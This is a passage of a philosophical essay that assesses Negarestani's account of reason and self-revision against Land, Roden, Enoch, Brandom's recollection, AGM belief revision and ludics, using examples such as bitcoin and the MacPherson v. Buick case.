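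The list of normative invariances might also be too short. Kanzi has a memory from the beginning, but the list omits storage, presumably because it sounds like a fact about how a mind is built. Yet a reasoner has to retain a premise long enough to reach the conclusion, and others can hold it to its commitments only if it remembers them or has them written down. Some requirements on how a mind works therefore follow from the norms, so the boundary between the normative and the causal-structural is less sharp than the short summary suggests.

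In the sentence on page 23, Negarestani also says that the mind becomes able to revise its false necessities *by* recognising its real ones. But the clerks in the trading house started using paper without first finding out what calculating necessarily involves. They noticed that one habit was causing errors and tried something else. People can revise well even when their list of necessities is bad, as it always has been on Negarestani's own account.

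### Is reasoning only one local form of intelligence?

Le, speaking for Land, thinks the whole list is parochial. He argues that Negarestani treats one species' way of being intelligent, talking things over in a community, as the condition of all intelligence. Land offers bitcoin as a rival example.

A digital coin is easy to copy, so Ruth could try to pay Omar and a shopkeeper with the same one. Banks prevent this by recording who has what. Bitcoin does it without a bank. Thousands of computers hold copies of a single ledger, and their owners compete to add the next batch of payments by searching for a number that solves a puzzle. The search uses a lot of electricity, but anyone can check the answer in an instant. The network treats the chain of batches with the most work behind it as the record, so a cheat would have to do more work than the rest of the network. Le quotes Land's claim that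 this yields "binding decisions without a referee". The network leaves out Ruth's second payment without anyone debating whether it is real.

Negarestani also describes the space of reasons as a game without a referee. But his players argue about whether a move was good, while the bitcoin network establishes only that a move counts. If a thief copies Omar's password and sends himself Omar's coins, the ledger records a valid payment, because theft and sale look the same in it. In August 2010 somebody exploited a bug to create about 184 billion bitcoins, though the limit was supposed to be 21 million. The software accepted the payment, but the developers and the people running the network judged that the ledger was wrong and gave reasons. Within hours the developers published a correction, and the people running the network switched to a chain without the extra coins.

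Bitcoin shows that a community can hand one kind of decision to a machine and be glad it did, but it isn't an example of a machine taking over the job of deciding what such decisions are for. Land is right that human judgement is always open to error and bias, but that includes the judgement of the people who write the software.

Le's other example is stronger. In connectionist models of the mind, intelligent behaviour comes from links between large numbers of simple units, without explicit rules or symbols. If intelligence works that way, he suggests, Negarestani has no right to insist on language. Negarestani can answer that this is a claim about how a mind is built, while his conditions concern what it does. Human brains are networks of simple units, and humans still argue with one another. Le also turns one of Negarestani's arguments against him. In an appendix, Negarestani denies that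 induction (generalising from past cases) could be enough for general intelligence, and says that a mind needs many methods working together. Le replies that the methods could combine in many ways, and asks why every combination should take the form of a conversation. The appendix, as Le reports it, contains no answer to that question.

Much of the dispute is about whether "intelligence" covers whatever solves problems, in which case markets, slime moulds and blockchains may all have some and human argument is one variety, or means being able to answer for what one claims, in which case only reasoners have it. Negarestani attacks "hard parochialists" for mistaking human quirks for the nature of mind. Moynihan credits him with a soft parochialism instead, which begins from the human case because it is the only one available and then tries to correct for it. Land adds that even if language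 has real privileges, they don't come with "a durable supremacy". Negarestani can agree, since something can be necessary for reasoning and still lose out to things that don't reason.

### Roden's posthumans

Roden doesn't need to claim that he has found another form of intelligence. He argues that we can't know in advance what the minds that come after us will be like. He lists the 2014 essay among works that, in his view, still cling to a human-centred ideal of rational self-mastery, and he lays out the position he opposes roughly as follows:

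1. Certain constraints hold for all agents.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can work out that these constraints hold for all agents.
3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. So humans can work out that the constraints hold for all agents.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.

So humans can already know that posthumans would meet the same constraints. Roden calls this *bounded* posthumanism. He defends the *unbounded* kind, which holds that humans can find out what posthuman agents are like only by making some or becoming one.

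For this he needs a definition of "posthuman" that doesn't already say what such beings are like. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) thinks the idea doesn't presuppose a human essence that posthumans would lack. He defines posthumans as descendants of ours, in a sense wide enough to include machines, that technology has made independent of human social systems. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) describes this as a "withdrawal" from those systems. He adds that if there is an essential human nature, "nobody knows what it is", so a theory should do without one.

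Suppose the owners of a fleet of asteroid-mining robots go bankrupt and stop sending instructions. The robots repair one another, build new ones, move to richer rock and defend their stores. After a century, they no longer need us or do anything for us. By Roden's definition they have disconnected, whether or not they ever exchange reasons.

The weakest premise in the bounded argument is that an agent can discover what all agents require by reflecting on its own case. A swimmer who has lungs can't infer that all swimmers have them. Negarestani would say that agency is different from swimming, because we learn what acting for a reason involves by understanding the idea, not by inspecting a sample of agents. That would be a good answer if acting for reasons were the only way to be an agent, but Roden leaves open whether there are others.

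Moynihan gives the best reply on Negarestani's behalf. He grants that there are probably many more possible intelligences than the human one. But he argues that all intelligible talk about them presupposes a grasp of right and wrong moves in thinking, and that this limits what a posthuman could be. As it stands, the argument limits what we can intelligibly say about posthumans more than it limits what they could be. Meteorologists have to follow rules of inference when they describe a storm, but this doesn't mean that the storm follows those rules.

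The reply works better as a point about the word "agent". A storm also moves about, persists and needs nothing from us, so Roden has to say why the robots are agents and the storm isn't. One option is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that something has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as if it had them. We would predict the robots well by assuming that they want ore. On Roden's account, Brandom objects that this makes the robots' beliefs depend on an interpreter. The interpreter must have beliefs too, and if those also depended on an interpreter, the chain of interpreters would never end. Brandom concludes that some beings must have thoughts in their own right, and that these are beings who assess one another's reasons.

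Brandom's regress argument shows that not all thought can be derived from interpreters, but it leaves open whether assessing reasons is the only way to have thoughts of one's own. The robots might have some other way, and Roden holds that we would have to investigate to find out.

If they don't, Negarestani keeps his invariants, but he must then accept that the robots are not reasoners, that the transferable entitlement to be called human does not extend to them, and that nobody could argue with them about who should have the asteroid. Roden could agree and point out that the future may belong to the robots anyway.

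### Why care about being a reasoner?

Even if every test had supported Negarestani, and reasoning did require all six items on the list, a person could still ask why she should want to be a reasoner. David Enoch raised a question of this form in his 2006 paper "Agency, Shmagency". He was criticizing constitutivism in ethics, the attempt by philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman to derive what we ought to do from what acting itself involves. He wasn't discussing Negarestani, so his question serves here only as a comparison.

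Enoch imagines someone who accepts that agents must have a certain aim but doesn't mind not being an agent. This person is content to be a "shmagent", who does nearly everything agents do but lacks that aim. Telling him that he isn't an agent gives him no reason to adopt the aim.

The usual answer to someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is that he can't step outside agency, because asking for reasons is already something agents do. Enoch responds with the example of a man who finds himself in a chess game he can't leave. Enoch questions whether this alone gives the man a reason to try for checkmate, since he could keep moving his pieces without caring who wins.

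The usual answer, that a question relies on the standard it challenges, supports only part of Negarestani's case. It succeeds if Ruth asks why she should accept that some claims rule out others, because she wants a reply that would rule something out and so must already accept that standard. But she can argue fairly about a collective project of self-revision and still decline to join it, so the same answer fails if she asks why she should join. If Negarestani tells her that she needs the project to stay intelligible to herself as a human, she can reply, as Enoch's shmagent would, that she already finds herself intelligible enough.

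If a reasoner can refuse a thing and go on reasoning, she can sensibly ask why she should want it, so this question applies to exactly those items that the tests showed she could give up without contradiction.

### A thin core or a thick one

Only a few requirements survive all this. A reasoner has to let some claims rule out others, distinguish a reason for a belief from a mere cause of it, and be able to change its mind because of that difference. A town of excellent reasoners could meet these requirements and still keep thousands of dogs in constant pain because they enjoy the noise. They have debated the practice in public, published the minutes, invited objections and removed every inconsistency anyone could find. When a visitor tells them that pain is bad whoever feels it, they ask her why, listen carefully, and are not persuaded. Dogs can't enter the space of reasons, so they have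 no vote and no transferable entitlement. The town would still qualify if we put back the requirements of language, community and continual improvement, since its debates get better every year.

Negarestani could say that the townspeople are also guided by justice but have misunderstood it. They will answer that, after long discussion, they understand justice to concern only those who can argue. If the core includes the aim of justice but not what justice requires, they have kept to the core. He could fall back on his 2025 demand that people keep their revisions reversible, and add a ban on irreversible acts. Killing a person silences someone who might later have corrected us, so the ban would protect human beings, including babies. It would do little for the dogs as long as the town keeps breeding them. It would also have forbidden the eradication of smallpox, which was irreversible and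 one of the best things anyone has done.

To condemn the town, Negarestani has to put something like "needless suffering is wrong" into the core. The townspeople will revise that value if they are allowed to, and if they aren't, he has placed it beyond the reach of argument, which is what he accuses essentialist humanists of doing with human nature. In his 2025 attack on Land, he says that when a position "immunizes itself against reasons", politeness towards it becomes complicity.

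People who write values into a fixed core don't always choose well. The German constitution puts human dignity out of parliament's reach, but the United States constitution protected the import of slaves from amendment for twenty years.

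## Whether the process is a specifiable procedure

A reasoner who knew exactly what she had to keep fixed would still have to decide what to do with everything else. When Ruth found that three of her claims couldn't all be true, she used her own judgement to choose which one to drop. In the 2014 essay, Negarestani often writes as though a system could make such choices. He asks for "a global updating system" and describes the "automation of reason". If he means a procedure, somebody should be able to write it down, give it to a stranger or a machine, and expect good revisions from either.

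### Five tests

Euclid's method for finding the largest whole number that divides two others is a procedure in the full sense. To use it on 48 and 36, divide 48 by 36, which leaves 12, and then divide 36 by 12, which leaves nothing. The answer is 12. The method passes five tests:

1. Its inputs are clear. It needs two positive whole numbers and nothing else.
2. A rule settles every step: divide the larger number by the smaller, then do the same with the smaller number and the remainder.
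3. There is never more than one way to go on. A method that did allow alternatives would need a rule for choosing between them.
4. It always ends, because each remainder is smaller than the one before and none can fall below zero.
5. Anyone can check the answer. 12 goes into 48 four times and into 36 three times, and no number above 1 divides both 4 and 3.

Few human institutions work like this. An English criminal court's procedure settles who speaks when, what evidence the jurors may hear, how many of them have to agree and where a convicted person can appeal, but it leaves the verdict to the jury. Negarestani's account could therefore fall short of Euclid's standard and still meet the court's, as long as people could look up its rules.

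### Steps, programs and systems

Negarestani's vocabulary is the weakest evidence that he has a procedure in mind. His e-flux essay "What Is Philosophy?" calls philosophy a "program" for thought's striving to determine itself, but in the American spelling he uses, the word can mean either a computer's list of instructions or a political party's list of aims. He introduces the "global updating system" while complaining about political movements that hold many commitments without working out how they bear on one another. He thinks Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams are doing better in their "#Accelerate Manifesto", where he sees a Marxist project updating itself. But he doesn't say which commitments they updated or how they chose them.

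The claim that reasoning has "algorithmic decomposability" is more definite. Negarestani means that we can break the ability to reason down into simpler abilities, which a creature could have without being able to reason. He says that reasoners go back and forth "stepwise" between saying and doing, and he explains this by *near-decomposability*, a term from the American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. In Simon's example of a building, heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly through the walls, so for an hour or two an engineer can work out what happens in each room as if the others weren't there. If reasoning is like this, someone could study or build it one part at a time.

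Negarestani uses "automation" in a similar sense, to mean building new abilities out of old ones, as long division is built out of multiplication and subtraction. He says this doesn't involve repeating identical processes or sticking to strict entailment, and he expects the new abilities to keep opening up further possibilities.

### Brandom on building abilities

Negarestani draws here on Brandom's *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), which is based on lectures. In the second lecture, *Elaborating Abilities* (2007), Brandom introduces automata as devices that *algorithmically elaborate* abilities. An ability is an algorithmic elaboration of other abilities if anything that had those abilities could gain it just by exercising them in the right order.

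One of the book's examples is a machine that recognises written laughter. It can tell the letters *h*, *a* and *o* and the exclamation mark apart, and it can move from one internal state to another. It must first receive an *h*, then an *a* or an *o*. After that, another *h* restarts the cycle, or an exclamation mark ends the laugh. The machine can now recognise "hahaha!", "hohaho!" and every longer laugh of this kind, although none of its initial abilities was an ability to recognise laughter.

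To extend this to reasoning, we would need a set of abilities that a creature could have without being able to talk or reason, but that would enable anything with all of them to talk and reason by following a program. *A Defence of AI Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* states this view as the claim that we can analyse the ability to use language into an arrangement of non-linguistic abilities.

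If this view is correct, a machine could reason, but Ruth still wouldn't have a procedure for deciding what to believe. Suppose scientists discovered the program that runs in her brain. It would describe what she did when she dropped C and when she made her mistake about the tides equally well. Omar's brain might run a similar program and keep C. To find out which of them had revised well, the scientists would need a standard that they couldn't get from either program.

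### Why Brandom thinks updating resists decomposition

Brandom himself doubts that reasoning decomposes in this way, and he argues against it in the same book. Anyone who can reason must be able to update their beliefs when they learn something, and he thinks this ability is the obstacle. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any of a speaker's beliefs may bear on any other, depending on what else she believes.
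2. So when she learns something, she has to pick out the few consequences that matter and ignore the rest.
3. Her language lets her describe endlessly many consequences that don't matter.
4. A creature without language can't form those descriptions and never has to ignore them, so it has no such ability for us to build hers from.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor invented a good example of a useless description. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle in the universe at a time when his fridge is on. When he switches the fridge off, every particle stops being a fridgeon at once, but this change doesn't matter.

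*A Defence of AI Functionalism* replies that creatures without language also have to update holistically, letting one piece of information affect many others. If they manage it, a functionalist can use their ability to explain ours. For example, a jay that has hidden food while another jay was watching will often come back alone and hide it somewhere else. It has connected what it knows about its rival with what it knows about its food. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only speakers update holistically, but Brandom could answer that jays deal with a narrow range of matters, and that a jay ignores fridgeons only in the sense that a stone does.

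Computer programs that converse in ordinary language are now better evidence than jays. They run on arithmetic, yet they can discuss almost any subject without being distracted by irrelevant facts like those in Fodor's fridge example. Brandom could deny that they have beliefs to update, but it is now harder to maintain that no arrangement of simple operations could pick out what is relevant.

He also describes training as another way of producing abilities. A teacher responds to what the pupil does, and each lesson depends on how the last one went, so nobody can write the whole course as a program beforehand. Negarestani's 2018 book fits this description better than his 2014 essay. Moynihan reports that the book sets out a "curriculum" for raising a child AGI, Kanzi, which acquires its abilities one layer at a time. Even when a curriculum fixes the order of the lessons, the teacher still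 has to decide how to respond when, for example, the pupil calls a purple thing red.

By 2018 Negarestani had become more cautious about algorithms too. In the excerpt from chapter 7 that Urbanomic published, he writes that "no amount of algorithmic base syntactic abilities can generate semantic abilities". Syntax concerns how signs combine, and semantics concerns what they mean. The philosopher John Searle went further, arguing that running a program could never amount to understanding. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but understands none of them. Negarestani thinks Searle makes meaning out to be more than it is, and he looks to interaction between speakers for what syntax lacks.

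Negarestani told Mackay at the book's launch that adding more learning algorithms won't produce standards for appraising and revising beliefs, although he thinks that computation at several levels could capture what we do with concepts. In the same published conversation, he calls our concepts "holistic" because one judgement commits us to others, as Kanzi had to learn with colours. This is hard to square with his 2014 use of Simon's idea of near-decomposability, because the more each judgement depends on the others, the less separable they are.

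### Rules that nobody can write down

Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2. He gets to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When his teacher objects, he says he is going on in the same way as before. She can give him another rule about what counts as the same way, but he can misunderstand that one too, and so on.

Negarestani uses this regress against the idea that reasoning consists of "rules all the way down". It shows that nobody could write a complete manual for revising commitments, since readers would need some unwritten ability to apply it, but not that no mechanism could carry out the steps. A pocket calculator adds 2 without consulting a rule about how to add, so no regress arises. The difficulty is in judging whether a mechanism has carried out the steps correctly. A calculator with a damaged circuit also does exactly what its circuits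 make it do, and only somebody who knows what addition is can say that it has gone wrong.

A process can use non-monotonic inference, in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion, and still be a specifiable procedure. Programmers have used non-monotonic systems for decades. In some of them, the computer treats a claim as false if it can't prove it, and withdraws that conclusion when someone supplies the missing fact. Negarestani is right that automating reason wouldn't make it monotonic, but that doesn't settle how much reasoning a program could do.

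Finding the conflicts would be a more serious problem for a global updating system. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently that no procedure can settle, for every set of statements in the standard logic of "all" and "some", whether the set is consistent. A computer that searches through possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but if there isn't, it may search for ever. Given enough time, Negarestani's "deontic trial" of people's commitments could therefore always find a contradiction if they were inconsistent, but it couldn't always confirm that they were consistent.

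This result doesn't apply to simpler logics, but checking can still take far too long. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the American philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how long it would take to test 138 unrelated beliefs for consistency by listing every combination of true and false. Even if each combination took no longer than light takes to cross a proton, the test would take longer than the universe has existed. Computer scientists have methods that are often much faster, but nobody has found one that is always fast, so anyone who wants to keep a large set of commitments consistent has to take shortcuts.

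### What the logic of belief revision leaves open

The best-known formal theory of what someone should do after finding the conflict is *AGM*, named after the Argentine legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón, the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and the Australian logician David Makinson, who published it in 1985. They set conditions, or *postulates*, for a rational change of belief. For example, the person's revised beliefs should include whatever she has just learned and be consistent unless the new information contradicts itself. If the new information doesn't conflict with anything she believed before, she should keep all her earlier beliefs.

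In the original theory, a person's beliefs include everything that follows from them. A later version, which works with short lists of beliefs, makes Ruth's case easier to follow. Before she met the newcomer, her list was K = {B, C}, where B says that whoever gives and asks for reasons is human, and C that only members of our species are. She now accepts D, that the newcomer reasons but doesn't belong to our species. She can't add D to the whole list, so she looks for the largest parts of the list that are consistent with D. B is consistent with D, and so is C, which gives her two candidates:

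R = { {B}, {C} }

The theory now requires a *selection function*, γ, which picks one or both of these candidates. Ruth keeps whatever the selected candidates have in common, and adds D. In symbols, her revised list is

K * D = (⋂ γ(R)) ∪ {D}.

| What γ selects | Ruth's revised list |
|---|---|
| {B} | B, D |
| {C} | C, D |
| Both | D |

In the last row, Ruth suspends judgement about B and C. All three outcomes satisfy the postulates, so the logic doesn't determine which one she should choose. Gärdenfors and Makinson later proposed ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, which is roughly how reluctant a person is to give them up. If Ruth ranks B above C, she will keep B, but she still needs some basis for the ranking.

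The theory also hides some of her choices by simplifying her situation. It takes D for granted, although she might reasonably have rejected it after five minutes with the newcomer. It assumes that her language stays the same, so it can't represent her learning to read the newcomer's diagrams. And in its original form it offers little guidance on how her ranking should change after a revision. This gap matters a great deal for Negarestani because he wants people to revise the standards they judge by as well as their beliefs.

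A process that revises its own standards can still be a specifiable procedure. In 1982 the American philosopher Peter Suber published a game called Nomic, in which every move is a proposal to change the rules, including the rules for changing rules. The starting rules fit on a few pages, and strangers can play it. But Nomic's players decide on proposals by voting, unless they have voted to change that rule, and for Negarestani a vote can't make a norm right.

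### What could choose for Ruth?

The closest thing to a selection function in the 2014 essay is Negarestani's rule that we should update or discard commitments that prevent revision. Under the same rule, commitments should also maintain or expand "the scope of construction". Ruth could apply this by keeping the claim that leaves people able to build and revise more. That seems to favour B, because B allows more beings to join in.

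The same advice could be applied in a hospital that has promised to ask patients before trying a new drug on them and to try every promising drug without delay. When an unconscious patient arrives, the staff can't keep both promises. Dropping the promise about consent would let them try more treatments and learn more from them. Negarestani would surely object that the patients' freedom counts too, but then somebody has to weigh that freedom against what the doctors could learn, and the rule gives no method for doing so.

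At the launch he mentioned another constraint, that whatever physicists now do with the concept of gravitation has to respect Newton's theory as a special case. Einstein's theory meets this condition because it gives almost exactly Newton's results where gravity is weak and things move slowly. The general rule is that a revision should preserve what the old view got right and explain where it stopped working. This rule would exclude many foolish revisions, but it often leaves several candidates. In 1961 the physicists Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a rival to Einstein's theory that also recovered Newton's results. Physicists needed precise measurements to show how little it could differ from Einstein's.

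The rule does not help Ruth choose between dropping B and dropping C. C remains true of everyone she had met before the newcomer, since they all belonged to our species, and B remains true of them too. Whichever claim she rejects therefore survives as a special case.

Negarestani also discusses Rudolf Carnap, the German-born philosopher whose late work he calls a hidden presence throughout the book. Carnap recommended replacing vague concepts with more exact ones suited to a particular purpose, as engineers do when they use different measures of hardness for a whole metal beam and for its crystals. He judged a replacement by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. These criteria can conflict. C gives "human" a more exact meaning than B does, because a laboratory can test whether somebody belongs to our species. But B may be more fruitful, since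 it explains why we hold some beings responsible and not others. Carnap left people to weigh the criteria according to what they wanted the concept for, but Negarestani hopes people will revise their views about what they should want.

### What ludics adds

Perhaps the choice could be made through conversation. Negarestani models conversation with *ludics*, a logic of interaction that the logician Jean-Yves Girard published in 2001. According to *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit*, a reader's overview of the book, Negarestani uses ludics on pages 365 to 376 to show how a language and the rules for using it could develop through dialogue.

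Girard starts with players, rather than with sentences and rules of proof as logicians usually do. A player's *design* is a complete plan for a dispute, listing a reply to each move the player is prepared to meet. At first the moves have only *addresses*, not meanings. The addresses work like numbered points in a debate, so a reply at 3.2 responds to what the other player did at 3. When two designs meet, each move triggers the reply at the matching address. The exchange succeeds if one player makes a special move called the *daimon*, which amounts to giving up. It fails if a player makes a move for which the other has no reply, or if the exchange goes on forever.

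Girard calls two designs *orthogonal* if their exchange succeeds. For any set of designs G, let G⊥ be the set of all designs that are orthogonal to every member of G. He then defines a *behaviour*, which plays the part that a proposition plays in ordinary logic, as a set for which

G = G⊥⊥.

A design belongs to G if it passes every test that all members of G pass. The meaning of a claim comes from the challenges its defenders can meet, and no referee has to set it beforehand. Unlike Brandom's scorekeeping, this gives Negarestani an exact rule for matching moves and an exact way for an exchange to end.

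Ludics doesn't represent why a player gives up. Suppose Ruth defends C against Omar all evening. She might give in at nine o'clock because he has refuted her, or at midnight because she wants to go to bed. The daimon marks both endings the same way. Ludics also doesn't determine whether D is true. If the newcomer is a puppet, somebody has to discover this by looking and then build it into a design.

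In the table of contents, Negarestani titles the chapter's section on interaction as game and computation "Enter the Copycat". Logicians who study games use "copycat" for a strategy they often illustrate with chess. A beginner plays two grandmasters at once, with black on one board and white on the other. He waits for the grandmaster playing white to open, plays the same move on the other board, and carries the reply back. If he keeps copying moves this way, he can't lose both games. The form of an interaction can therefore guarantee a result even for a player who has no idea why any of his moves was good.

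### An engineer's method

Negarestani offers standards of criticism, and he can reply that nobody should have expected a selection function from him. Engineers build good bridges without a master rule for choosing between designs. His approach resembles that of Karl Popper, who described how scientists could test and reject bad theories but denied that there was any method for inventing good ones. In 2025 Negarestani defined rationality as a set of practices that make revision meet resistance, a definition that *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude* quotes in French. Someone can apply such practices without knowing in advance which revisions will survive them.

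He takes his working method from *Re-Engineering Philosophy for Limited Beings* (2007) by William Wimsatt, an American philosopher of biology. Wimsatt stresses that *heuristics*, shortcuts that save effort but sometimes give wrong answers, tend to go wrong in predictable ways. For example, an engineer who tests a component on its own will tend to miss faults that come from its connections with other parts. If she knows this, she can look for those faults separately. Wimsatt also trusts a result more when several independent methods lead to it. Ruth could talk to the newcomer herself, ask strangers to question it and have somebody examine how it works inside. A script might pass one of these checks, but it would be much less likely to pass all three.

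Negarestani adds that a change at one level sometimes requires a change at another, seemingly unrelated level. Suppose the nurses on a ward keep giving patients the wrong drug, and retraining them has little effect. Then somebody notices that the pharmacy buys two drugs in nearly identical boxes. The hunch that different packaging would help can be stated as what Negarestani calls a *manipulation conditional*: if x is changed while conditions W hold, y will result. Here x is the packaging, W covers the ward's existing staff and routines, and y is a fall in errors. The hospital can test the hunch by using different boxes on one ward for a month and counting the errors.

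This is much closer to the court's kind of procedure, because the staff have steps to follow in order and a way to check the result. It works so well because everyone already agrees that giving patients the wrong drug is bad. When the staff must choose between prolonging life whenever they can and keeping dying patients comfortable, they can predict accurately what each policy would do and still disagree about which to adopt.

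The engineer's outlook might even push Ruth the other way. Wimsatt argues that when many later parts of a system depend on an early one, changing the early part is dangerous, so evolution and sensible engineers mostly leave it alone. Negarestani doesn't adopt this idea in the essay, but it would translate naturally into a selection function that gives up the claim with the least depending on it. Laws about inheritance, voting and medical research all rest on the assumption that their subjects belong to our species, so Ruth would probably keep C.

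At the launch Negarestani also asked whether this refining leads anywhere. A concept such as life may break up into different concepts at different scales, with no prospect of putting them back together. He borrows a contrast from the philosopher André Carus between drifters, who follow the fragments wherever they lead, and engineers, who keep the global concept in view and try to reintegrate them. This contrast describes an attitude rather than a reason to expect convergence. Statistics can provide such a reason in the case of a coin. Suppose Ruth expects it to land heads a third of the time and Omar expects two thirds, and each treats that expectation as worth three earlier tosses. If it then lands heads 70 times in 100, she should expect heads 71/103 of the time (about 69%) and he should expect 72/103 (about 70%). They nearly agree because they count the same tosses in the same way, but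 two communities that disagree about justice may well disagree about what counts as evidence.

Negarestani may not need convergence, since he thinks that ends such as justice are inexhaustible. Newson's complaint that Wolfendale makes endless revision a final goal would not worry him much here, because many good procedures never finish. Hospitals will always have to control infections, for example, but each inspection ends with the staff knowing what to clean. Negarestani gives no comparable rule for ending a single round of revision. Even if Ruth and Omar agree to keep every question open in principle, they still need to know by Friday whether the newcomer may own a house.

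If he is offering standards and a method, he has to give up his striking 2014 claim that reason has a "revisionary program over which human has no hold". People have a hold on it whenever they rank Ruth's beliefs, weigh exactness against fruitfulness or decide that an argument has gone on long enough. Negarestani half concedes this in the same essay when he says that rationalism "cannot by itself institute" systematic revision. Someone has to start the revision, choose what it covers and decide when it ends. Anyone who put his program into practice would have to answer the question "who decides?", which he dismisses.

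## Whether the process is a history told in retrospect

Negarestani has no rule from which Ruth could have worked out that she should give up C, the claim that only members of our species are human. He may not need one, because people often judge a change of mind in retrospect. Fifty years later, a teacher in Ruth's town might tell her class that the townspeople had always cared about who could answer for what they said, that they had confused this with belonging to the right species, and that Ruth cleared up the confusion. On this reading of Negarestani, Ruth's revision was reasonable if someone can tell a history like the teacher's, in which Ruth brought out a standard that people had already been following, though badly. Brandom finds the idea in Hegel and calls this kind of retelling *recollection*.

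### How a judge uses the past

In his Vienna lectures, *Recollection and Recognition* (2019), which draw on his book about Hegel, *A Spirit of Trust*, Brandom takes norms to be both social and historical. They are social because people hold each other to account, as Ruth and Omar already do. But if one of them promises to help with the harvest and the harvest fails, holding each other to account doesn't settle what the promise requires. To settle that, people have to look at how they have applied the norm before and work out what they meant by it.

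Past decisions alone can't settle how new cases should be decided. Brandom is troubled by the question of how the judgements people have actually made could settle what they ought to say in new cases, as quoted by the president of the Theopolis Institute, an American Christian study centre. Suppose cases differ in only four yes-or-no respects, which makes 2⁴ = 16 kinds of case. If the courts have decided six of them, ten remain open, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rules agree with every decision so far.

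Brandom's model for dealing with this is a judge in the common law, which develops through court decisions rather than statutes. The judge selects some earlier cases as precedents, states the principle she finds in them, and uses it to decide the new case.

In 1916, for example, New York's highest court had to decide whether Buick was liable to Donald MacPherson, who was thrown from his new car when a wooden wheel collapsed. Manufacturers normally owed a duty of care only to whoever bought from them directly, and MacPherson had bought from a dealer. But the court had made exceptions. In 1852 it held a medicine seller liable for labelling a jar of poison as dandelion extract, even though the victim had got it from a druggist. It later held the builder of a bad scaffold and the maker of a coffee urn that exploded liable too. In the 1870s, however, it had found the makers of a flywheel and a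 steam boiler not liable.

Writing for the majority, Benjamin Cardozo found that the court had been protecting people from anything likely to endanger life if carelessly made. He set the boiler case aside as special. A car clearly qualified, so MacPherson won. No earlier judge had stated the rule so broadly, but in Cardozo's telling they had been gradually working towards it since 1852. Brandom calls a history like this "expressively progressive", because each decision clarifies something already implicit in the earlier ones. Cardozo's ruling then became a precedent that later judges could follow, narrow or reject.

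### Where Negarestani looks back

Moynihan thinks Negarestani's 2018 book does for artificial minds what Cardozo did for MacPherson. In it, Negarestani argues that intelligence has long been making itself artificial. The clerks who moved their sums onto paper would be an early instance. Moynihan takes this to show that research on artificial general intelligence is happening for reasons, not just because one cause led to another. He calls this history the research's "ultimate legitimation and galvanization", and says in a footnote that Negarestani is clearly reconstructing what Brandom calls a "cumulative trajectory".

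Moynihan argues that only an ideal can be imperfectly realised. Unlike a half-built bridge, a landslide that stops halfway doesn't fall short of anything. So if writing and calculating machines were imperfect steps towards an artificial mind, people were already following a norm directed at one, and today's researchers have inherited it. He concludes that their work continues the Enlightenment and isn't optional.

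The "if" is the weak point, because a historian has to decide that the abacus was a step towards an artificial mind before she can see it as an imperfect one. She therefore assumes what Moynihan wants to use the history to show. Even a real aim that people have pursued for centuries may be a bad one. Spears, bows, guns and missiles are successively better ways of hurting people from a distance, and engineers had reasons for each improvement, but this doesn't oblige anyone to build the next missile.

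The 2014 essay contains a stranger version of the idea. Negarestani describes inhumanism as "a force that travels back from the future", and revision as an acid that rushes backwards in time to rewrite the present. This can make sense without anything moving backwards. The American philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun. Similarly, the judges of 1852 decided a case about a jar of poison, and Cardozo later made it a precedent about cars. He changed what their decision committed later courts to, without changing what they had done. When Ruth accepts the newcomer, her old statements about responsibility come to support a conclusion she never had in mind.

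Parts of the essay also conflict with this reading. Cardozo needed the old cases to show that his ruling was an improvement, but Negarestani wants revision to erode the link between present commitments and their past. He contrasts updating with redeeming, and ends by saying that there is "no point in staring back at what once was". But he also says that revision cultivates "the positive trends of the past", and somebody has to look back to find out which trends those were. Perhaps he objects only to looking back in order to restore something. That would be consistent, but then people who keep replacing their portrait of the human should keep a record of the earlier ones, because otherwise they couldn't show that the latest was an improvement.

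Recollection fits even less well with another of the book's aims, a project that Negarestani describes as coming from "nowhere and nowhen". Every recollection is made by a particular person at a particular place and time, as Cardozo's was in New York in 1916. Moynihan addresses this by treating the view from nowhere as an inexhaustible end, like justice, which people work at in particular periods but which doesn't belong to any of them.

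Mathematics seems to work this way. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number has a history, but anyone can check it today without knowing that history. Nobody can check Ruth's revision that way. If a later recollection makes it reasonable, it is reasonable from the standpoint of the people recollecting it. If it was already reasonable from nowhere and nowhen, the teacher in Ruth's town is only reporting the fact, and Negarestani still has to explain what made it reasonable.

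### One past and two recollections

Suppose two historians agree about every date and every invention in the history of calculation, from clay tablets and the abacus to printed tables and pocket calculators. The first says that people have been moving thought out of their heads and into things, one piece at a time, and that the next step is to build something that thinks. The second says that people have been getting rid of drudgery to keep their judgement for matters that deserve it. Clerks recorded the figures on paper but still decided which ones to add. She thinks the next step is a better tool, and that a machine that took over the judging would betray the tradition.

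Both histories are coherent. Each historian finds a norm implicit in the earlier inventions and can explain the failures as well as the successes. If Moynihan's history makes artificial minds non-optional, the second historian's makes it non-optional to stop before we reach them.

Cardozo's court faced the same problem. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett accepted the same precedents but dissented, and would have found for Buick. In his telling, the court had made exceptions only for things dangerous by nature, such as poison. MacPherson's car was going eight miles an hour, and Bartlett thought a bad wheel at that speed was no more dangerous than a bad wheel on a carriage.

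In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that a judge choosing between interpretations that fit the record should prefer the one that shows the law in its best moral light. This is sensible advice, and many people would say that it favours Cardozo. But the judge can't tell from the precedents which interpretation is morally best, since both fit them. Likewise, the two historians would have to argue about whether it is good to build a mind, which they were supposed to learn from the history.

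### Guidance before a choice and approval after it

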